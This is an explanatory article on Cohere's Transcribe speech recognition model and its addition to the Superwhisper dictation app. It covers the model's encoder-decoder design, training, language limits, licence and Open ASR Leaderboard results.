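# Cohere's Transcribe speech recognition model in the Superwhisper dictation app

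## Dictation apps, speech models and the two companies before 2026

In late July 2026 Superwhisper, a small Toronto company, added Cohere's Transcribe speech recognition model as an option in its dictation app of the same name. Cohere, an AI company also based in Toronto, had released the model in March. According to BetaKit's *Superwhisper partners with Cohere for all-Canadian voice-to-text AI*, the companies presented the pairing as an all-Canadian product that can run on the user's own laptop or phone without sending data to a foreign-owned cloud.

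### From key press to inserted text

People speak at around 150 words a minute and most type at about 40, according to Superwhisper's *Dictation*. Dictation apps exist because of this gap. Many software developers have recently started using them because AI coding agents need long instructions, which are quick to give by voice.

To dictate with Superwhisper on a Mac, the user holds down a key (the right Command key by default), speaks and releases the key. The app passes the recording to a speech recognition model, which returns text. An optional second step passes that text to a language model, the kind of model behind chatbots, which can turn a rambling sentence into a tidy email. The app then pastes the result at the cursor in whatever program is open. Superwhisper's *Quickstart* lists two permissions this requires from the operating system, one for the microphone and one called accessibility,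 which lets the app insert text into other programs.

Much of what users experience as the model's quality comes from the app's own processing. Superwhisper's *Changelog* lists features that cut silence out of a recording, delete "uh" and "um", fix capitals when the cursor is mid-sentence, and load the speech model into memory while the user is still talking. The app also keeps a custom vocabulary of names and terms it should try to spell correctly, and it can replace a spoken phrase with stored text, such as a link to the user's calendar.

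A speech model only converts audio to text. Its maker does not need to know about clipboards and cursors, and the app's maker does not need to collect thousands of hours of recordings and train a network on them, so the two are often different companies. Superwhisper offers on-device models from OpenAI, Nvidia and Cohere, cloud models from Deepgram and ElevenLabs, and a cloud model under its own name. These models are not interchangeable, though. The app needs separate software to run each family (whisper.cpp for OpenAI's models, for example), and language support and live transcription vary by model.

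### Measuring accuracy and speed

The usual measure of accuracy is the word error rate (WER). Someone compares the model's output with a reference, a transcript made by a human, and counts the words the model got wrong. In the notation of Tabrej, Deb and colleagues (2025), in *Automatic Speech Recognition in the Modern Era*,

WER = (S + D + I) / N

where S is the number of substitutions (one word in place of another), D the number of deletions (missing words), I the number of insertions (added words) and N the number of words in the reference.

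Suppose a user dictates "Please send the signed contract to Anjali before Friday noon", which is ten words, and the app inserts "Please send signed contract to Angela before Friday at noon". The model has dropped "the" (a deletion), written "Angela" for "Anjali" (a substitution) and added "at" (an insertion), so the word error rate is (1 + 1 + 1) / 10, or 30%. Lower is better. Added words count as errors but do not lengthen the reference, so a model that adds many extra words can score above 100%.

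Two of the three errors in the example are harmless, but the third sends a contract to the wrong person. The formula weighs all three equally, which is why Tabrej and colleagues call the measure "a blunt instrument". The criticism has some merit for dictation, because names and technical terms are the hardest words for a reader to correct.

A second difficulty is deciding what counts as a difference. Some models write "3" where others write "three", and some leave out punctuation. Researchers therefore normalise both texts before comparing them. Srivastav, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *Open ASR Leaderboard*, which describes a public ranking of speech models, remove punctuation, capitals and filler words and standardise numbers and spelling. Radford, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Robust Speech Recognition via Large-Scale Weak Supervision*, found that normalisation cut error rates by up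 to half on several datasets, usually because of a quirk in the reference text, such as a space inside every contraction. They also warned that a normaliser tuned on one model's output may understate that model's errors. Two error rates are comparable only if they come from the same recordings and the same normaliser. If the normaliser removes commas and capitals, a low error rate is no evidence that the model gets them right, though people dictating emails will notice mistakes in them.

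At 150 words a minute, a 10% error rate means about fifteen errors a minute. Halving the rate leaves seven or eight, which is still enough to make rereading worthwhile.

Speed has a simpler measure. The speed factor, or RTFx, is the duration of the audio divided by the time the computer takes to transcribe it. At a factor of 20, a minute of speech takes three seconds and a ten-second dictation takes half a second. At a factor of 100 the same dictation takes a tenth of a second, which few people would notice, whereas an hour-long meeting takes 36 seconds instead of three minutes. (Some authors use the inverse, the real-time factor, for which lower is better.)

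The speed factor depends on the machine as well as the model. Srivastav and colleagues ran their tests on an Nvidia A100, a data-centre processor, with up to 64 recordings at a time. Superwhisper times its on-device models on an Apple M4, a chip for personal computers, according to its *Under the hood*. A factor in the thousands on the A100 therefore doesn't mean that a laptop handling one recording from one speaker will reach a similar figure.

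### Inside a speech model

A speech model is a neural network, and its parameters are the numbers that training adjusts. OpenAI's Whisper models have between 39 million and 1.55 billion parameters, and Transcribe has 2 billion, according to Cohere's model card (2026). Models with more parameters tend to be more accurate, but they need more memory and computing time. The Whisper downloads in Superwhisper range from 75 megabytes to 3 gigabytes, or about two bytes per parameter.

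Many of these networks have an encoder, which turns sound into numerical features, and a decoder, which turns the features into text. In rough outline, Whisper first cuts the audio into 30-second pieces and computes a spectrogram for each, a grid of how much energy the sound has in each of 80 frequency bands every 10 milliseconds. The encoder converts this grid into a sequence of features, each of which carries information from its own moment and from the rest of the piece. The decoder then produces the text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, computing the probability of each token from the features and all the previous tokens. Tabrej and colleagues write this probability as P(yᵢ | y₁…yᵢ₋₁, X), where X is the audio.

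Because each token depends on the ones before it, the decoder learns which words are likely to follow others, which helps when the sound alone is ambiguous. But generating tokens in order is slow. Other decoders avoid much of this delay. One older design, connectionist temporal classification (CTC), predicts a symbol for every slice of time in parallel, then merges repeats and drops blanks, so that "CC-A-TT" becomes "CAT". It is very fast, but it predicts each letter independently of the one before, so it often needs a separate language model to correct its spelling.

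A model is open-weight if its maker publishes its parameters, also called weights, so that anyone can download and run it. The training data may still be private. OpenAI published Whisper's weights and the code for running them, but not the audio it had trained on. A dictation app can run an open-weight model on the customer's machine, so the app's maker does not have to pay for a transcription server.

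On-device processing keeps the audio on the user's computer, while cloud processing sends it over the internet to a server, which sends back the text. Tabrej and colleagues list privacy, a quicker response and independence from a connection as the advantages of on-device processing, and limited memory and computing power as the difficulty. The quicker response depends on the machine, because an old laptop may well take longer to process the audio than a server and the network together. In an app with two models, each can run on the device or in the cloud. Superwhisper says its users commonly follow on-device speech recognition with a cloud language model, which sends only the text off the computer.

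### Whisper and Parakeet

On-device dictation of useful quality became practical for small developers in 2022, when OpenAI released Whisper. Speech models of the time did well on the datasets they had trained on and much worse on others. Some made fewer errors than humans on LibriSpeech, a standard collection of read audiobooks, but about twice as many as humans on other recordings. OpenAI trained Whisper on 680,000 hours of audio and matching transcripts from the web, including 117,000 hours in 96 languages other than English, and tested it on datasets it had not trained on. Whisper did not beat the models specialized for LibriSpeech on that dataset, but OpenAI reported that it made half as many errors as they did across a range of others. OpenAI hoped developers would use Whisper to add voice interfaces to their software.

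Several features suited Whisper to dictation. Radford and colleagues had trained it on largely unedited transcripts, so its output included punctuation and capitals and could go straight into a message. Users of older dictation software often had to say "comma" aloud. Whisper came in five sizes, the smallest of which could run on almost any computer. Because anyone could run it, a single programmer could build a product on it.

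Whisper is now old for a speech model, and many apps have replaced it with Parakeet, a family of small, fast open-weight models from the chipmaker Nvidia. Hugging Face's *Open ASR Leaderboard* (2025) compared an early version of Parakeet with Whisper Large v3 on long English recordings and found it about 40 times as fast, with a slightly higher error rate (6.68% against 6.43%). Later versions removed that drawback in English. In Srivastav and colleagues' figures for March 2026, Parakeet v2 had an average error rate of 6.05% on short English clips and a speed factor of 3,390, compared with 7.44% and 146 for Whisper Large v3. Parakeet v2 also had well under half as many parameters.

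Parakeet v2's remaining disadvantage was that it handled only English. *Canary-1B-v2 & Parakeet-TDT-0.6B-v3* (Sekoyan, Koluguri and colleagues, 2025) introduced its successor, a 600-million-parameter model that covers 25 European languages, compared with Whisper's 99. Parakeet v3 and Whisper had the same average error rate, 4.81%, across German, French, Italian, Spanish and Portuguese, so speakers of those languages had little reason left to use the slower Whisper.

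Superwhisper added the English Parakeet model on 10 July 2025 and the multilingual one on 28 August. The first version transcribed words that nobody had said in very short recordings. The company announced a fix two weeks later, but it still warns in its documentation that Parakeet can do this on single words and can handle punctuation poorly. Superwhisper did not add custom vocabulary to the Parakeet models until October, and it turned the feature off for the multilingual ones two days later. Other apps offered Parakeet too. The programmer Simon Willison (2025) tried it that November in MacWhisper, a Mac transcription app, and thought it worked very well, and OpenWhispr's *Models & Providers* lists it as an on-device option. By the time Transcribe arrived, Parakeet was Superwhisper's default on-device model.

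### Superwhisper

Neil Chudleigh built Superwhisper as a side project. In 2014 he had co-founded PartnerStack, which runs affiliate programmes for software companies, and he worked on it for nearly ten years. He said on Deepgram's podcast *AIMinds #014* that he had wanted good dictation for himself and found Apple's "very, very bad". Deepgram supplies some of the app's cloud models. The Mac version came out on 24 July 2023 and the iPhone version on 17 April 2024, according to Product Hunt's *superwhisper* page. The company's own release list starts in August 2023, which is consistent with the Mac date. Versions for Windows and Android followed.

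At first, every model in the app ran on the user's device. Chudleigh later added cloud models, partly for people with older machines. In mid-2026, Superwhisper's *Careers* page described a profitable four-person team in Canada without outside investors, and the company still advertised "Millions of transcriptions, 100% on-device" there. That claim is hard to reconcile with the app, since the company sells several cloud models in it and the first mode set up for a new Mac user relies on them.

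Superwhisper's free tier allows unlimited dictation with on-device Whisper models. On a Mac, the larger Whisper models required payment until 26 August 2026 and have been free since. According to the app's *Plans & Pricing*, Pro costs $8.49 a month, $84.99 a year or $249.99 once, and adds Parakeet, Transcribe, the cloud models and the language models that rewrite text. New users can try everything in Pro for 3,000 words, perhaps twenty minutes of talking.

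Nico DiPlacido, Superwhisper's head of sales and marketing, told BetaKit that individuals once brought in 80 to 90 percent of revenue, but that business plans now account for 40 percent. Superwhisper remains a small firm with many competitors. The market leader, Wispr Flow, had been in talks over a valuation of 2 billion US dollars.

### Cohere

Cohere was founded in 2019, according to its own description in a release from Mila, a Montreal AI research institute. It sells AI models and finished software to organisations. Its main workplace product is North, a platform for AI agents that carry out office tasks. Its business never included consumer apps, and it did not include speech until 2026. In its release notes of 26 March 2026, Cohere (2026) called Transcribe "our first transcription model".

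Cohere's stated reasons for the model had more to do with companies than with people dictating emails. Cassie Cao, the Cohere product manager responsible for it, told BetaKit's *Q&A* that organisations handle large volumes of recorded speech every day and want it transcribed quickly and accurately, including speech with several speakers and different accents. Meeting notes were among the uses she had in mind. Asked about Granola, a meeting-notes app, she pointed out that it does not build its own models from scratch, and thought Cohere might one day work with a company like it.

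## March 2026: how Transcribe was built

Cohere's engineers chose a conventional, well-tested design for Transcribe and spent most of their time on the training data, according to a technical post published on 26 March 2026, the day of the release (Cohere, 2026). The design has a very large encoder and a small decoder. Much of it comes from Nvidia, which also makes Parakeet, so the two rival models in Superwhisper have more in common than one might expect.

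### From a recording to a spectrogram

Suppose the user dictates for ten seconds. According to Cohere's model card, the software around the model first converts the recording to 16 kHz, or 16,000 measurements of the sound wave per second, and averages stereo channels into one. A 16 kHz rate captures frequencies up to 8 kHz, which is enough for speech but not for music. The clip is now a list of 160,000 numbers.

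The next step is a spectrogram like that of the original Whisper models, but with 128 frequency bands instead of 80. The software measures each column over a 25-millisecond window, which it moves in steps of 10 milliseconds. These settings come from Hugging Face's *CohereAsr*, the documentation for running the model in a widely used software library. The bands follow the Mel scale, which divides low frequencies more finely than high ones, roughly as human hearing does. Because a quiet "f" can matter as much as a loud vowel, the software takes the logarithm of the energy in each band. The result, a log-Mel spectrogram, has about 1,000 columns of 128 numbers each.

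The software splits long recordings into pieces of up to 35 seconds. To avoid cutting a word in half, it cuts at the quietest moment in the last five seconds of each piece. The model transcribes each piece separately and the software joins the texts, so an unusual name may be spelled two ways in the transcript of one meeting. Dictations are usually too short for this to matter. Transcribe also has an advantage over Whisper on short clips, because it processes a three-second clip as it is, while Whisper first pads it with silence to 30 seconds.

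### The Conformer encoder

The encoder has to identify the speech sounds in the spectrogram, which takes both fine detail and wider context. A "t" is a short silence followed by a burst of noise, so the encoder has to compare neighbouring columns to recognise it. But Scottish and Texan speakers pronounce the same vowel differently, so the encoder also needs evidence of the speaker's accent, which is spread over the whole clip.

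A Conformer is a network that combines an operation for each. Convolution slides a small filter along the sequence and computes each output from a few neighbouring positions, with the same filter weights everywhere. Attention computes each output as a weighted average over all positions in the clip, however distant, and derives the weights from the content of the positions themselves. Gulati, Qin and colleagues (2020), in *Conformer*, built both into a block that the encoder repeats many times. For an input x, the block computes

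x₁ = x + ½ FFN(x)

x₂ = x₁ + Attention(x₁)

x₃ = x₂ + Conv(x₂)

y = LayerNorm(x₃ + ½ FFN(x₃))

where FFN is a small feed-forward network that processes each position on its own and LayerNorm rescales the result. Every step adds a correction to what came before, so the block refines its input and does not have to rebuild it.

The Google researchers removed or changed parts of the block to see which ones mattered. Removing the convolution raised the word error rate on the harder part of LibriSpeech from 4.5% to 4.9%. They considered convolution the most important difference from an ordinary Transformer, the standard network built on attention. But the way attention encodes the distance between two positions looks at least as important, since simplifying it later in the same experiment raised the rate from 5.0% to 5.6%. Running convolution and attention side by side worked less well than running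 one after the other.

Attention takes a lot of computation because it compares every position with every other. Ten seconds of speech, or 1,000 columns, would need a million comparisons per layer. The original Conformer therefore merged every four columns into one before the first block, which left 250 positions and 62,500 comparisons. *Fast Conformer with Linearly Scalable Attention for Efficient Speech Recognition* (Rekesh, Koluguri and colleagues, 2023) describes a version that merges every eight. Three convolution layers at the start each halve the sequence, which leaves 125 positions of 80 milliseconds and 15,625 comparisons. At 150 words a minute, an average word still spans five positions.

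Rekesh and colleagues at Nvidia made their changes one at a time and timed the encoder on 20-second clips. The extra halving raised its speed from 169 to 303 clips a second. Using convolutions that needed less computation at the start, and a filter nine positions wide instead of 31 in the blocks, raised it to 467. The error rate fell from 5.19% to 4.99%. Earlier designs had mostly gone no further than merging in fours, partly because of CTC, the decoder that predicts a symbol for every slice of time. CTC fails if the text has more symbols than the audio has positions, which happens easily when the symbols are single letters. Transcribe's decoder doesn't have this restriction.

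Transcribe has 48 of these blocks and represents each position by 1,280 numbers, according to KevinLi11's *Cohere Transcribe 03-2026 (LLM-ASR)*, a version adapted for Huawei's processors. The model closely resembles Nvidia's. OpenVoiceOS's *Cohere Transcribe 2B*, a conversion of the model to a common exchange format, notes that Transcribe's code reuses the settings class of Parakeet's encoder and that the conversion runs unaltered in software written for Nvidia's Canary. Canary, the larger model that Nvidia released alongside Parakeet v3, joins Parakeet's type of encoder to a Transformer decoder, according to Hugging Face's *Transformers documentation*. Transcribe uses the same design, but Cohere trained all its parameters from scratch.

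### A small decoder

The decoder turns the 125 positions into text. It has eight Transformer layers and a vocabulary of 16,384 tokens, and it writes one token at a time, like Whisper's decoder. Each layer applies attention twice, once to the tokens written so far and once to the encoder's output. If the user said "Please send the signed contract" and the decoder has written "Please send the", it next draws mainly on the part of the clip that contains "signed". The decoder stops when it produces a special end token.

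The software begins the text with a row of control tokens, which parakeet-rs, a code library for running speech models, lists in full. Two specify the language, one turns punctuation on or off, and another determines whether "twenty-three" is written as a numeral. The last two turn off timestamps and speaker labels. Canary uses the same row, and the language appears twice because Canary can also translate. If the two languages differ, it writes its text in the second. In Transcribe they are always the same.

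Cohere put more than 90% of the parameters in the encoder. The sizes of OpenVoiceOS's full-precision files confirm this. The encoder takes up 7.59 gigabytes and the decoder 0.68 gigabytes. At four bytes per parameter, that is about 1.9 billion and 170 million parameters, or 92% and 8% of the total.

This makes the model fast because the encoder runs only once per clip, while the decoder runs once per token. The encoder processes all the positions in parallel, but each decoder run has to wait for the previous one to finish. Ten seconds of speech contains about 25 words, or perhaps 35 tokens with punctuation, so the decoder runs about 35 times. A computer transcribing a single recording spends much of each decoder run fetching parameters from memory. Transcribe fetches the encoder's 1.9 billion parameters once and the decoder's 170 million 35 times, roughly 8 billion in all. A decoder with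 1.7 billion parameters would have to fetch about 60 billion for the same clip.

Rekesh and colleagues ran into this bottleneck in an experiment that used a Transformer decoder to generate structured descriptions of spoken commands. When they replaced the encoder with their much faster one, the total time fell only from 210 to 191 seconds, and the decoder took up most of the remaining time. Cohere also cites Distil-Whisper and OpenAI's Whisper Large v3 Turbo, two versions of Whisper with most of the decoder layers removed, as precedents for its choice.

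The encoder still has a lot of computation to do. Passing 125 positions through 1.9 billion parameters takes about 240 billion multiplications, against some 75 billion for a model of Parakeet's size. A graphics processor can do far more of these at once than an ordinary processor. *How Far Can the Gemma 4 Speech Encoder Go* (2026) timed the Arabic version of Transcribe that Cohere released in July. On a graphics processor, the model reached a speed factor of 157 with 16 recordings at a time and 222 with 32. On 16 threads of an ordinary processor, it reached 9.2, while a 600-million-parameter model from Nvidia reached 22.6. Transcribe is fast for a model with 2 billion parameters, but a user with an older laptop may well be better off with a smaller model.

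### Language models and transducers

Several of Transcribe's closest competitors use a complete language model as their decoder. Their developers attach an audio encoder to an existing language model and train the two together to continue a piece of audio with its transcript. According to Cohere, Qwen3-ASR from the Chinese company Alibaba and IBM's Granite Speech both work this way. This approach takes less compute to train, as Cohere concedes, because the language model has already learned spelling and grammar before it is trained on audio. It has probably also learned more names. However, generating each token requires running a much larger network.

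Qwen3-ASR also does things that Transcribe cannot. It detects the language itself and covers 52 languages and dialects, according to *Qwen3-ASR Technical Report* (2026). It does not produce timestamps directly, so Alibaba's researchers trained a separate model of 600 million parameters to line up a finished transcript with the audio in 11 languages.

Cohere's case against such decoders is weaker on a busy server than its post suggests. A server that transcribes many recordings at once fetches the parameters once for all of them, so a large decoder adds less time per recording. The smaller Qwen3-ASR, with 600 million parameters, transcribes 2,000 seconds of speech in one second when it handles 128 recordings together. The Decoder's *Cohere releases open source model that tops speech recognition benchmarks* includes a chart by Cohere in which Transcribe has a speed factor of 525 and Nvidia's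 Canary Qwen, a 2.5-billion-parameter model whose decoder is also a language model, has 418. Avoiding a large decoder should save more time on a personal computer with one speaker, a use that Cohere's post hardly considers.

Parakeet has a different decoder, a token-and-duration transducer. An ordinary transducer goes through the encoder's positions in order. At each one, a small network combines the audio at that position with the latest text tokens and outputs either a token or a "blank", meaning there is nothing more to write there. The transducer moves to the next position only after a blank. It therefore needs at least 125 steps for ten seconds of speech, plus one for each token, and most steps output blanks.

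Xu, Jia and colleagues (2023), in *Efficient Sequence Transduction by Jointly Predicting Tokens and Durations*, added a second output, which predicts how many positions to skip. The model treats the two predictions as independent of each other:

P(token and skip) = P(token) × P(skip)

Here "token" includes the blank, and both probabilities on the right depend on the current position and the text so far. If the decoder writes "send" at position 10 with a duration of 4, it continues at position 14. It makes its longest jumps during pauses. In tests on German, skipping up to eight positions at a time made the whole model 2.82 times as fast as one with an ordinary transducer, with nearly the same error rate (3.95% against 3.99%). On English, it was about twice as fast.

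Each of these steps also takes far less computation than a run through eight Transformer layers. In Xu and colleagues' speech recognition experiments, the part of the decoder that handles text used only the last two tokens. Transcribe's decoder uses the entire text so far and the entire clip, which should help it with punctuation and with words whose meaning only becomes clear later in the sentence. Rekesh and colleagues compared the two approaches on English-to-German translation, with the same encoder. The Transformer decoder took 161 seconds and the transducer 45, but the Transformer's translations were clearly better (31.4 against 27.9 on BLEU, a measure of overlap with human translations). Translation is hard for a transducer because German word order differs from English and the transducer cannot go back. In transcription, the words come in the same order as the sounds, so the transducer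 is at much less of a disadvantage.

### Training

Cohere trained Transcribe on 500,000 hours of transcribed audio in 14 languages, compared with 680,000 hours in almost a hundred languages for the first Whisper. The engineers examined the model's errors in several rounds and added synthetic data in response. They also filtered parts of the collection with their own cleaning program.

The training objective was cross-entropy, the standard one for models that predict tokens:

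L = −Σ log P(yᵢ | y₁…yᵢ₋₁, X)

Here yᵢ is the correct token at step i and X is the audio. A correct token adds 0.11 to the loss if the model gives it a probability of 0.9, and 2.3 if the model gives it 0.1. Training adjusts the parameters to reduce this sum. Xu and colleagues' transducer has to sum over every possible alignment of text and audio during training, whereas Transcribe learns where to direct its attention as a by-product of predicting the right tokens.

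Cohere's engineers built the vocabulary by running byte-pair encoding on text sampled from the training data. This procedure starts with single characters and repeatedly merges the most frequent neighbours, so common words become one token and rare ones several. If a character is missing from the vocabulary, the model can spell it out in bytes, the units in which computers store text. Sixteen thousand tokens is not many for 14 languages that include Chinese, Japanese and Korean. A small vocabulary reduces the number of parameters in the decoder, but it also splits text into more tokens, and the decoder has to run once for each.

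To prepare the model for noisy rooms, the engineers mixed background noise without speech into the recordings. The signal-to-noise ratios ranged from 0 decibels, where the noise is as powerful as the voice, to 30 decibels, where the voice is a thousand times as powerful. Some public datasets have lower-case transcripts without punctuation, and a model trained on them naively would learn to leave out commas at random. Cohere set the punctuation switch to "off" for those recordings so that it could use them without degrading the model's normal output.

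Cohere's post mentions Multilingual LibriSpeech, a collection of audiobook recordings, as a dataset of this kind. Cohere also used the dataset's test recordings to compare Transcribe with other models. This is common practice, and legitimate as long as the test recordings stay out of the training data, but the results are a better guide to accuracy on audiobooks than on dictated emails. Cohere reports that it searched its training data for overlap with test sets. It does not describe its method or say how much overlap it found, and outsiders cannot repeat the search without the data.

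The post and the model card also don't give the sources of the 500,000 hours or a breakdown by language, so a Greek speaker can't tell whether 50,000 of those hours were in Greek or 500. They don't explain how Cohere made the synthetic recordings or how many there were, and Cohere calls its methods for balancing the mixture "proprietary". Work on the data took up most of the development time, so much of how Cohere built the model remains undisclosed.

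### Languages and limits

Transcribe supports English, German, French, Italian, Spanish, Portuguese, Greek, Dutch, Polish, Arabic, Vietnamese, Mandarin Chinese, Japanese and Korean. Parakeet v3 doesn't support the last five because it covers only European languages. Transcribe, however, doesn't support Swedish, Ukrainian or Czech.

Transcribe requires a language code before it starts, according to Hugging Face's documentation, because the code goes into the control tokens at the start of the text. Whisper has a similar token but can predict it from the audio. Transcribe was always given the correct language in training, so it never had to learn to recognise it. An app can let the user choose the language or run a separate language detector first.

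Transcribe is also unreliable on speech that mixes languages, because Cohere trained it on recordings that each contain a single language. Cohere has observed it handle sentences that switch between English and another language, but did not train it for this and does not guarantee it. This is a drawback in a Montreal office, where people may well use English and French in one sentence. The cause appears to be the training data rather than the architecture, since the later Arabic version has the same architecture and Cohere lists conversations that mix Arabic and English among its strengths.

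Transcribe also lacks timestamps and speaker labels because of how it was trained. An attention decoder does not record when each word occurs, whereas a transducer writes each token at a known position in the audio. But attention decoders can learn to write times into the text, as Whisper does, and Transcribe's vocabulary already contains the control tokens for both features. FriendliAI's *Dedicated Endpoints*, a catalogue of models for rent, includes a modified Transcribe with both features switched on. Cohere evidently left them out of the first model, and it left them out of the Arabic version too. People dictating emails do not need them, but they matter for meeting notes, one of the uses Cohere's product manager had in mind, because a transcript of five people without names is hard to follow.

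The most serious limit for dictation is invented text. Cohere warns that Transcribe, like most models with an attention decoder, is "eager to transcribe, even non-speech sounds", so it can turn the hum of a fan into words. A transducer can output a blank at every position, but Transcribe's decoder can write nothing only by ending the text. If it gives some word a higher probability than the ending, it writes that word and continues with plausible text. The noise in its training data may not have helped, because Cohere's engineers mixed it into recordings of speech, which teach a model to ignore a fan behind a voice. To learn to write nothing, the model would need recordings of the fan alone, paired with an empty transcript, and Cohere does not mention any. Parakeet's blanks don't fully prevent invented text either, given the trouble Superwhisper had with very short recordings.

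Cohere recommends filtering audio before it reaches the model, using either a noise gate, which mutes everything below a certain loudness, or a voice activity detector, a small model that determines whether anyone is speaking. The app's developer has to add this filter. Audio without speech is less of a problem in an app where the user holds down a key to speak than in one that listens all day, though users sometimes pause to think after pressing the key.

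### The licence and the words "open source"

Cohere released Transcribe's weights under the Apache 2.0 licence, which lets anyone use, change, redistribute and sell the model without asking or paying. Those who pass it on must include the licence, keep the copyright notices and mark the files they have changed, but they do not have to publish their own code. The licence also covers any Cohere patents that the model would infringe, although a user who sues over patents in the model loses that protection. The model comes without a warranty, and the licence allows the use of Cohere's trademarks only to say where the model came from.

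Superwhisper could therefore have put Transcribe into its paid plan without speaking to Cohere. Many developers did something similar. OpenVoiceOS published its conversion under the same licence and credited Cohere, and the developer of the Huawei version needed no partnership either. The official download on Hugging Face does require approval, and Microsoft's instructions for running the model on its cloud include waiting for it. Since the licence allows anyone to post a copy elsewhere, the approval step is more useful for counting downloads than for preventing them.

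Cohere calls Transcribe an "open source research release" in its documentation, and The Decoder and other press outlets repeated the term. Its licence, Apache 2.0, is approved as open source by the Open Source Initiative. But software licences are written on the assumption that the recipient gets the source code, the form in which a programmer would want to make changes. The model is a file of 2 billion numbers, which is not much like source code. A programmer can adjust it with further training, but cannot see why it contains those numbers or produce it again.

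To deal with this, the initiative published a separate definition for AI in October 2024. An open-source AI system must come with its parameters, the complete code for training and running it, and enough information about the training data for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system. The definition does not require the data itself to be public, which some free-software advocates thought too lenient. Developers may withhold recordings they cannot legally share if they describe where these came from and how they selected and processed them. They must also list the public datasets and say where to obtain the rest.

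Transcribe meets the requirement for parameters, and the code for running it is public. But Cohere's post and model card include no training code, and the description "curated audio transcript pairs" is far too vague for someone to build an equivalent. The initiative's definition allows private training data but requires more information about it than Cohere gives, so Transcribe counts as an open-weight model, not an open-source one. This matters little for Superwhisper, since an app's maker needs the right to ship the model and perhaps to train it further. It matters more to researchers who want to check the training data for test recordings, and to speakers who want to know whose voices the model learned from.

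## March to July 2026: what the public leaderboards showed

Transcribe entered the Open ASR Leaderboard in first place. On 26 March 2026, its average word error rate in English was 5.42%, compared with 5.47% for Zoom Scribe v1. Cohere advertised the ranking, and Superwhisper cited the leaderboard in July when it added the model to its app. A lead of 0.05 percentage points depends heavily on how the leaderboard computes its average.

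### How the leaderboard scores English

Hugging Face started the leaderboard in September 2023. By late March 2026 it ranked 86 models from 26 organisations. To enter a model, a developer submits a script that runs it, along with the resulting scores. Hugging Face checks the script on its own hardware before listing the model.

The English ranking uses eight test sets, nearly all cut into clips of 30 seconds or less. The leaderboard's software normalises the texts, computes a word error rate for each set and averages the eight rates. In the table, the lengths come from Srivastav and colleagues and the error rates from the model card Cohere published at release.

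| Test set | Type of speech | Hours | Transcribe | Zoom Scribe v1 | Whisper Large v3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AMI | Meetings | 9 | 8.15% | 10.03% | 15.95% |
| Earnings22 | Company earnings calls | 5 | 10.84% | 9.53% | 11.29% |
| GigaSpeech | Audiobooks, podcasts, YouTube | 40 | 9.33% | 9.61% | 10.02% |
| LibriSpeech clean | Audiobooks | 5.4 | 1.25% | 1.63% | 2.01% |
| LibriSpeech other | Noisier audiobooks | 5.1 | 2.37% | 2.81% | 3.91% |
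| SPGISpeech | Financial meetings | 100 | 3.08% | 1.59% | 2.94% |
| TED-LIUM | TED talks | 3 | 2.49% | 3.22% | 3.86% |
| VoxPopuli | European Parliament | 5 | 5.87% | 5.37% | 9.54% |
| Average | | | 5.42% | 5.47% | 7.44% |

Each test set has the same weight, so three hours of TED talks count as much as a hundred hours of financial meetings. This rule put Transcribe first. If every hour of audio counted equally, Zoom's model would have led with an error rate of about 4.3% to Transcribe's 5.0%. That ranking would hardly be fairer, because the financial meetings set, SPGISpeech, would make up 58% of the score.

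None of the eight sets contains dictated messages. Dictation has one speaker close to the microphone, like an audiobook, but is unrehearsed, like a meeting. Transcribe made more than six times as many errors on the meetings as on the clean audiobooks, so its average error rate is a poor guide to how accurately it will transcribe a dictated email.

### The March results

The leaderboard gives no speed factor for Zoom's model, which is a cloud service.

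| Model | Average word error rate | Speed factor | Languages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transcribe | 5.42% | 525 | 14 |
| Zoom Scribe v1 | 5.47% | – | 1 |
| Parakeet v3 | 6.32% | 3,330 | 25 |
| Whisper Large v3 | 7.44% | 146 | 99 |

The most important comparison for Superwhisper's customers is with Parakeet v3, the app's default. Transcribe made about a seventh fewer errors, or roughly eight a minute instead of nine and a half in speech at 150 words a minute. Parakeet was more than six times as fast as Transcribe on the leaderboard's Nvidia A100. Transcribe made about a quarter fewer errors than Whisper Large v3 and ran 3.6 times as fast.

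Srivastav and colleagues found that the models with the lowest error rates paired a Conformer encoder with a Transformer or a language model, while transducers and CTC models were much faster. The best transducer, Parakeet v2, ranked tenth, and the best CTC model ranked 34th. Parakeet and Transcribe both fit this pattern.

Cohere claimed in its release post that Transcribe had three times the throughput of "similarly sized competitors", which was only partly right. The claim holds for Alibaba's Qwen3-ASR, which has 1.7 billion parameters and a throughput of 148, but not for Nvidia's Canary Qwen, which has 2.5 billion parameters and a throughput of 418. IBM's Granite Speech 4.0, with only 1 billion parameters, reached 280. The model card's wording, "up to three times faster", is more accurate.

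Transcribe's results also varied widely by type of speech. Of the nine models in Cohere's table, it had the lowest error rate on AMI, where several people talk in a meeting room. It came sixth on the earnings calls and eighth on the financial meetings of SPGISpeech, where it ranked behind even Whisper and made almost twice as many errors as Zoom's model. The weak results on financial speech are awkward for a model that Cohere designed for companies.

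### Other languages and long recordings

Transcribe came fourth in the leaderboard's separate ranking for German, French, Italian, Spanish and Portuguese, with an average of 3.83%. It was behind two cloud services, ElevenLabs Scribe v2 (2.67%) and AssemblyAI Universal 3 Pro (3.23%), and Voxtral Small (3.70%), an open-weight model from the French company Mistral. Voxtral Small has 24 billion parameters, twelve times as many as Transcribe, and a speed factor of 42 compared with Transcribe's 491. Transcribe ranked highest among the models in the published table that a personal computer could reasonably run.

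After English, French is the most important language for a Canadian product. Transcribe's error rate in French was 4.05%, compared with 5.42% for Parakeet v3 and 6.36% for Whisper Large v3. Its relative advantage over Parakeet was larger in French than in English. Whisper did better than Transcribe in Portuguese (4.96% against 5.60%). All the multilingual test recordings are of people reading aloud, for example Wikipedia sentences or audiobooks, so the results are weak evidence of how accurately the model transcribes spontaneous French.

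The leaderboard has no results for Transcribe's other eight languages. Cohere reports that, in its own measurements, the model matched or beat the best open-weight competitor in each of them. For Chinese, Japanese and Korean, Cohere counted wrong characters instead of wrong words, as is usual for languages where word boundaries are absent or hard to define.

A third ranking covers English recordings longer than 30 seconds, including earnings calls, TED talks and interviews. Transcribe's average word error rate rose to 9.73%, which put it fifth, behind four closed services: ElevenLabs Scribe v2 (7.32%), AssemblyAI Universal 3 Pro (8.34%), Speechmatics Enhanced (8.80%) and Rev AI Fusion (9.54%). It still beat every other open-weight model that Srivastav and colleagues list, including Parakeet v3 at 10.7%.

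They do not know why the closed services do so much better on long audio. They suggest that the services' developers may have trained their models further on this type of recording, and that models differ in how they split audio and treat false starts and repetitions. Transcribe may well lose accuracy on long recordings because it transcribes each piece separately.

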